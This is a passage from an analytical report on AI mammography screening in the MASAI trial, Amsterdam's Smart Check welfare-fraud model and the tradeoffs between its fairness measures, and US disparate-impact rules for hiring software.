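The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings than the control group. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, estimate that a radiologist reads mammograms from 29 women an hour. At that speed the trial saved about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time radiologist. But MASAI counted readings rather than minutes, so the time saved would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each image when reading alone.

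The financial saving is modest. Lyth and colleagues put the cost of a reading at €2.70 and the AI licence at €1.90 per examination. For 1,000 women, 920 fewer readings save about €2,500 and the licence costs €1,900, which leaves about €600. The AI group also had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women, at €371 each, which would use up nearly all of that. The main benefit for the health service is that it saves the time of specialists who are hard to hire.

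Lyth and colleagues nevertheless predict a much larger saving. They simulated 1,000 women attending screening every two years from age 40 to 74, and estimated that AI would save €59,320 in total over the women's lifetimes. They also estimated that it would add 10.8 quality-adjusted life years, or about four days per woman. This measure counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

Almost all of this saving comes from cheaper cancer treatment, and it depends on an assumption that MASAI's final results do not support. The simulation treats every extra cancer found with AI as one that would otherwise have become an interval cancer, so its simulated interval cancers fall by about half. In the trial, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Finding a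 cancer one screening round earlier may also save money and lives, but the simulation's figures are probably too high.

The result also depends on how a country organises screening. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms* models England's programme with AI replacing one of two readers, and estimates a saving of £8.19 per woman. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* estimates that AI there would cost $303,279 for each quality-adjusted life year gained, and concludes that it is not cost-effective at current prices.

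### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers at the start. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. One explanation is that AI helped radiologists find cancers early, and later screenings will find similar cancers in the control group. The other is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Women with such cancers go through surgery or other treatment they didn't need.

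Hernström and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the types of cancer found. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they started and are the main concern in overdiagnosis. About half of these were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also treats the results as a sign of real benefit.

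The grades are reassuring, but the small size of the tumours is weak evidence because both early detection and overdiagnosis produce small tumours. Only 21 of the 53 extra invasive cancers belonged to the faster-growing subtypes. MASAI covered a single screening round, and later rounds could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the number of cancers diagnosed in a control group that continued with ordinary screening should gradually catch up, while a lasting gap would make overdiagnosis the likelier explanation.

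### Other countries, products and radiologists

Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and had no data on race or ethnicity. They found similar gains in sensitivity across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, in which tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71% with AI and 60% without it. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that less experienced ones might get different results, particularly when reading alone.

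Studies outside Sweden have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a research review, reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's national programme and from 5.7 to 6.7 in a German study of 463,094 women. These studies did not assign women at random, and their detection figures do not show whether interval cancers would stay within MASAI's margin. The Epic sepsis model's results varied across hospitals, which is a reason to check performance locally.

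Software also changes after a trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. An update could therefore improve detection at screening without reducing interval cancers, and a hospital can't assume that MASAI's results apply unchanged to the version it buys.

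The same caution applies to the rule for dividing the work. Linköping University Hospital has two radiologists read examinations that score 8 to 10, which is more cautious than MASAI's rule and saves fewer readings. Lyth and colleagues simulated a system in which no radiologist reads examinations that score 7 or less and one reads the rest. In the simulation, this system cut screening costs the most but halved the health gain. MASAI provides no direct evidence about it, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

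### Deaths and the next trials

Screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but as Sánchez points out, none of MASAI's three main analyses measured them. The interval-cancer rate is a proxy. To support it, Gommers and colleagues report that the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. They suggest that earlier detection might allow milder treatment and improve survival. However, these comparisons are descriptive, and even the larger difference, in aggressive cancers, has a 95% interval from about 51% fewer to 8% more, which is compatible with no difference.

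The ScreenTrustMRI trial tested another use of AI in screening, selecting women who had normal mammograms but a high estimated risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI scan. A health service using this approach would have to weigh the cancers found against the cost of the extra scans.

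England began a much larger trial of AI-assisted screening, called EDITH, in November 2026. It has a budget of £10 million and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will run at 30 sites, and comparing them should show how much the benefits vary between screening services.

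## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which applications for welfare benefits its staff should investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more of the applications with errors, and treat different groups fairly. The first two aims are easy to quantify, but for the third the city had to choose between several measures of fairness that gave different results for the same model.

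Earlier Dutch systems had given Amsterdam good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, and used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021 (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The article comes from a joint investigation of Smart Check by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

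### How the model selected applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Payments may arrive late during the investigation. According to city figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, the city's screening model, was meant to replace the caseworker's first selection. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

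The model used 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

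A flag led to a review by staff, not an automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third person from a different department made the decision.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious, so the data was not a fair sample of applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city also admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively, so two employees could have labelled the same application differently.

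### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and its code through a public records request. Data protection law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

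| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

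The false discovery rate is the share of the model's flags that are mistakes, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. This rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so the model was worse for them by this measure, but it was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the others.

Each measure reflects a reasonable idea of fairness. Under statistical parity, the model flags equal shares of both groups, so neither gets more scrutiny. The four-fifths rule in US hiring uses a similar comparison. If false discovery rates are equal, a flag is equally reliable for both groups. If false positive rates are equal, people who have done nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their nationality.

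Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric a measure of the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because staff need to check only the applications that the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to find out which of the unflagged applications were in order.

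However, the city's measure can show equality even when the model wrongly flags one group's applicants at a higher rate among those who did not need investigation. This can happen because the groups' base rates, the shares of applicants who did need investigation, differ. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who did not need it, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the city's measure would have shown perfect equality, but the model would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation and 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

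Requiring equal rates of wrong flags across groups also does not limit how many people are wrongly flagged. If caseworkers wrongly flag 3% of one group and 4% of another, a model that wrongly flags 12% of both is fairer by this measure but worse for both groups. The requirement therefore needs a separate cap on wrong flags.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement between the measures follows from arithmetic, and a better choice of features would not have removed it. Call the base rate p and the positive predictive value PPV. The true positives make up a share p × sensitivity of all applicants. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. A PPV of 60%, for example, means 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the false positive share, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share of applicants who did not need investigation, gives the false positive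 rate:

> False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Smart Check's sensitivity was about 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants, so the formula gives:

- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the model's flags had been equally reliable for both groups and it had found the same share of cases in each, the false positive rate would have been 67% higher for non-Dutch applicants.

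*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with that difference equal reliability made unequal error rates unavoidable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that a data-processing error had inflated ProPublica's overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive rates.

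Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three requirements: scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted trait must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't have it. A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect, and it can come close only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing a model with caseworkers does not avoid the problem.

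An organisation can still choose which inequality to accept. Suppose Amsterdam had brought the false positive rate and sensitivity for non-Dutch applicants down to the Dutch level:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, with Dutch error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 59% | 44% |
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% | 37% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 33% | 28% |
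| False positive share | 14% | 18% | 10% |

The gap in the share flagged nearly disappears, but the gap in the false discovery rate almost doubles. The false positive share, Amsterdam's own measure, now favours the non-Dutch. The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but a model that predicted better could narrow all of these gaps together. They therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

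### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city examined how the first model performed on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts had reinvestigated the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

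The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it tried reweighting. This method makes some training examples count for more than others, without changing any labels. Suppose 1,000 past investigations cover 700 applicants with a Western nationality and 300 with a non-Western one, and staff labelled 47% of the first group and 60% of the second investigation-worthy. Reweighting then works as follows:

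1. The developers count the cases in each combination of nationality and label.
2. They calculate how many there would be if nationality and label were unrelated. Staff labelled 509 of the 1,000 cases investigation-worthy, so 50.9% of each group would carry that label.
3. They divide the expected number by the actual number to get a weight for each case in the combination.
4. They train the model again with these weights, so that a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.2 counts 1.2 times as much as usual.

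| Combination | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 329 | 356 | 1.08 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 371 | 344 | 0.93 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 180 | 153 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 120 | 147 | 1.23 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 50.9%, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with risk.

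This worked on the city's measure, as the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the project could continue because the model was now fair.

Other measures got worse after reweighting. The model's flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been more reliable than its flags on Dutch ones. Reducing wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants meant requiring stronger evidence to flag them, which substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The false positive rate had already been higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city had not noticed because its bias tests did not cover whether applicants had children.

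Smart Check had no data on applicants' nationality, which may explain what happened to parents. Reweighting could change a non-Western applicant's score only by changing how the model used features such as assets or past addresses. Those changes applied to everyone with the same features, whatever their background.

### Who bears the cost of reweighting

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data to find out when reweighting shifts errors onto a smaller group. In one set-up, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose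 by only 2 percentage points.

The reason, as the weights in the example above show, is that reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the base rate of the whole population. The larger group dominates that rate, so its predicted risk moves only a little while the smaller group's moves a lot.

The gap between the groups' shares of missed cases shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The usual checks would not have revealed this, because they would have shown only a smaller gap and a change in overall accuracy of less than 0.1 points. Ionescu and colleagues recommend that developers compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting instead of looking only at the gap.

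Whether a missed case harms anyone depends on what a flag leads to. Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where a missed case can mean a patient goes untreated. In Amsterdam a flag led to an investigation, so lowering the predicted risk of non-Western applicants spared some of them from being investigated. This harmed the applicants who were flagged instead, and the city if it missed real errors. The simulated models also had each person's group as an input. Ionescu and colleagues warn that reweighting may have different effects when a model has to rely on correlated features, as Smart Check did.

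### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, and they found problems at almost the same rate as caseworkers' investigations had. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

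A 2024 account from Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, is more favourable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the performance is probably more reliable, because Lighthouse had the pilot's totals for each group and describes the results in more detail. The city said it stopped because it could not be sure the model did not discriminate, which is consistent with both accounts.

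A pilot of 1,600 applications is too small to distinguish small differences between groups from chance. Suppose half of the applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. That is about 22% more women than men, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% fewer to 62% more. The same relative difference would be statistically significant if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men, because there would be more mistakes to count.

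Lighthouse Reports compared eight pairs of groups, defined by sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. The calculation used for Booking.com's many tests gives up to a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck alone. One surprising gap in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence of either bias or fairness in the model.

A threshold set too low can explain the rise in investigations. The model was trained on cases of which more than half were worth investigating, and its scores reflected that share. A well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation if half of all applications do, but only about a 9% chance if 7% do. At the 7% rate, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports also considers the threshold too low and thinks the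 city could easily have raised it.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have corrected the reversal of the bias. One possible cause is a distribution shift between the investigated people in the training data and the applicants in the pilot. Caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate may have created part of the link between nationality and risk. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with 30 faulty applications in each group. Caseworkers investigate 60 Dutch applicants and 47 non-Dutch ones, and find 28 faulty applications in each group. The base rates among the people investigated are then 47% and 60%, the same as in Lighthouse's figures, even though both groups made the same number of errors.

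If nationality and errors were less closely linked among the pilot's applicants than in the training data, reweighting would have corrected for a difference that barely existed. Ionescu and colleagues saw this in one simulation, where a decision tree with almost no gap between groups before reweighting had a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction afterwards. Overcorrection is therefore a plausible explanation for Amsterdam's result, but the pilot was too small to distinguish it from chance.

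### When the labels are biased

All of these fairness measures treat the staff's final judgement as the truth, so a model that repeats the staff's mistakes appears correct. The same problem arises with sepsis cases that clinicians overlook. Reweighting can weaken the link between nationality and the label, but it cannot identify the wrong labels.

Chouldechova raised the same problem about COMPAS. Courts want to predict who will commit another crime, but the data record only who was caught. She cites FBI statistics in which police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, comparing the groups' error rates based on arrests will be misleading.

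A well-known case from American healthcare shows how much the choice of label can matter. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half.

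A test of the system's predictions would not have found the fault because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the system predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Cost was the wrong thing to predict. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. Obermeyer and colleagues built a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

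Amsterdam's label recorded a judgement about whether an application deserved investigation, and the city had no easy replacement for it. A hospital, by contrast, can measure patients' needs by counting their chronic illnesses instead of the dollars spent on their care. Amsterdam could have tested how reliable the judgement was by giving two employees the same applications, with names and nationalities removed, and counting how often they disagreed. To find errors among applicants whom caseworkers never suspected, the city would also have had to investigate a random sample, which would have put more blameless people through the kind of investigation the project was meant to spare them.

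### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city took the unusual step of testing its own caseworkers for bias. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women more often than men. Without these results, officials could have judged the model only against perfect equality, a standard nobody had shown the existing process to meet.

In the pilot, the model's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' had been. The model and the caseworkers may have made similar mistakes. Or the staff who checked the flags may have been less inclined to find fault with Dutch applicants and women, so that more flags on these groups counted as wrong, whoever had raised them. The pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so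 the city had no human results from the same months.

A randomised experiment would have provided them. The city could have assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, and had investigators check the flags without knowing where they came from. By the sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments, the city would also have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to reliably detect a difference between wrong-flag rates of 10% and 12.2%. That is four times as many people as the pilot included. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications and brought the total close to the number needed.

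Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants and to women overall and still discriminate against migrant women. For example, if there are four equally large groups and the model wrongly flags 15% of Dutch men, 5% of Dutch women, 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women, its error rate is 10% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike. Testing each subgroup separately would reveal these differences, but each comparison would include even fewer people.

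### Whether the city should have stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. By then the project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Some people who had worked on the model thought stopping was the wrong decision. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that it meant going back to caseworkers, whose selection was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed publication several times.

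The argument is a good reason not to assume that caseworkers are fair. It would better support keeping Smart Check if the model had clearly outperformed them in some way. By Lighthouse's figures, the model led to more investigations but was hardly any better at finding errors, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the uncertainty about discrimination. If the more favourable evaluation is right, the case for another year of testing was stronger.

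The city also applied a standard that was impossible to meet. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that development stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty", and no sample of applicants can provide that certainty. The city could instead have tested whether the difference in false positive shares between groups was within a set limit, such as the 3 points in the lender's fairness requirement. The whole confidence interval has to lie within that limit, so a model tested on 800 people in each group, with about 10% wrongly flagged, could have passed only with almost no observed difference. With 3,200 people in each group, it could have passed with an observed difference of up to 1.5 points.

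The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare, called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and some other features in response, but the council still objected to scoring applicants at all. When journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always maintained it was there. Evidence that caseworkers are biased therefore does not rebut the council's objection, which did not depend on caseworkers being fair.

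In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International similarly calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration everywhere. It argues that such systems single people out for resembling past offenders, not for anything they have done, and that technical corrections cannot remove biases that come from society. The first objection also applies to much human screening, however, because a caseworker who acts on a hunch about an applicant does something similar. Amnesty's other main point, that governments have published very little evidence that these systems work, fits Amsterdam's experience better.

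The law does not yet specify which fairness measure a city should use. TUe's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical tests of fairness overlap with the legal test for discrimination. For instance, if a city set a separate threshold for each nationality to equalise error rates, it would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their nationality.

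De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. The same conflicts between fairness measures would arise, since the share of eligible people who apply probably differs between groups too. But anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of an investigation.

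## Hiring tools and two tests of unequal selection

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and applicants now use the rule to challenge software that scores CVs.

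Amsterdam compared how often its welfare model was wrong about each group. American employers usually start by comparing the share of each group that they select. This is simpler because they can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well.

### The four-fifths rule and the two-standard-deviation test

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

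Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. To apply this to hiring, analysts divide the difference between two selection rates by its standard error:

> z = difference in selection rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

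Here p is the share of all applicants selected, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. A z of 1.96 corresponds to the customary 5% limit for significance. The four-fifths rule and this test can give opposite verdicts:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 5,000 | 20 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 47% | 50% and 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| z | 3.0 | 1.3 |
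| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| Two-standard-deviation test | Fails | Passes |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.27 to 1.34 |

The large employer's gap is almost certainly real (p = 0.003), but it is small. Although the small employer's gap is large, it comes from only four people. If that employer had selected two more people from the disadvantaged group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed.

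The significance test protects employers from blame for differences due to chance. Suppose a tool selects each applicant with a probability of 40%, and 20 people from each group apply. In about 55% of such samples, one group will have an impact ratio below 0.8. Large employers also need the four-fifths rule, which protects them from liability for trivial differences. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ by 2.8 standard deviations, even though the impact ratio is 0.996.

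Some experts therefore treat a disparity as disparate impact only if it fails both tests, which would clear both employers in the table. The Guidelines are more flexible. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be excused if it is based on small numbers.

A rule that flags a tool only when it fails both tests can miss large gaps at big employers. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40.5% of another. The ratio is 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. With 5,000 applicants in each group, it selects 475 fewer people from the second group, a gap of more than nine standard deviations.

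The ratio is also a poor guide when an employer selects very few people or nearly everyone. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail the four-fifths rule, although they differ by half a percentage point. Rates of 96% and 80% pass it, although the second group is rejected five times as often as the first.

A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative than either test's pass-or-fail result. An employer could require the whole interval to lie above 0.8, or above a stricter limit. The large employer's tool would meet the 0.8 requirement, but the small employer would need more data. Even a tool that selected half of each group would need about 155 applicants per group to meet it.

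### What an employer has to prove

A disparity alone does not make a practice illegal under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
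2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) reduces this to the question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law.

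The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Criterion-related validity means scores predict or correlate with job performance. Content validity means the test resembles important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a trait the job requires, such as patience.

Criterion-related evidence bears on both the fairness of a hiring tool and whether it is worth buying. Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well and the tool selects half of them. If the correlation between being selected and doing well is 0.2, then 60% of those selected will do well, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. An employer that can't show such a gain has no defence for the disparity and no good reason to buy the tool.

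This evidence is hard to get. With records on 100 employees, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The employer can also observe job performance only for the people it hired. And if it measures performance by managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings will make a biased tool look valid.

Machine learning makes it easier to search for an alternative, because developers can train many versions of a model and compare them on the same stored applications. Suppose 70% of the people a tool selects do well, and removing one input, such as gaps in employment, would halve the disparity between groups. It would be hard to prove that the new version is equally effective. By the sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments, showing that the new version's success rate is at most 1 percentage point lower would take about 34,000 hires with each version. A margin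 of 5 points would take about 1,300. The statute sets no margin, so the outcome of a case could depend on how large a loss of performance a judge considers negligible.

### The federal government's change of position

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to uncover practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory.

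The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

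The opinion would make such cases much harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and requires employers to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work as well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses. Under this reading, an employer could defend a CV-scoring tool without data showing that its scores predict performance.

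The opinion's concern about the burden of validation is reasonable, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone, which is a lot for a small company. However, Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour fits badly with that wording. *Ricci* also allows employers to consider fairness when they design a test, before anyone takes it. An employer can therefore reduce its legal risk by comparing versions of a tool before using one, rather than changing the results afterwards.

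Several agencies have acted on the new position. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect on 26 October, and HR Daily Advisor reports that it eliminated the department's only regulations containing the Guidelines. The EEOC planned to withdraw its version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

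Title VII remains in force, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and employers must still justify their practices. According to National Law Review, withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the standard method for justifying those practices, though courts may keep using its principles. Some states are also adding their own rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

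### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results, including impact ratios. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

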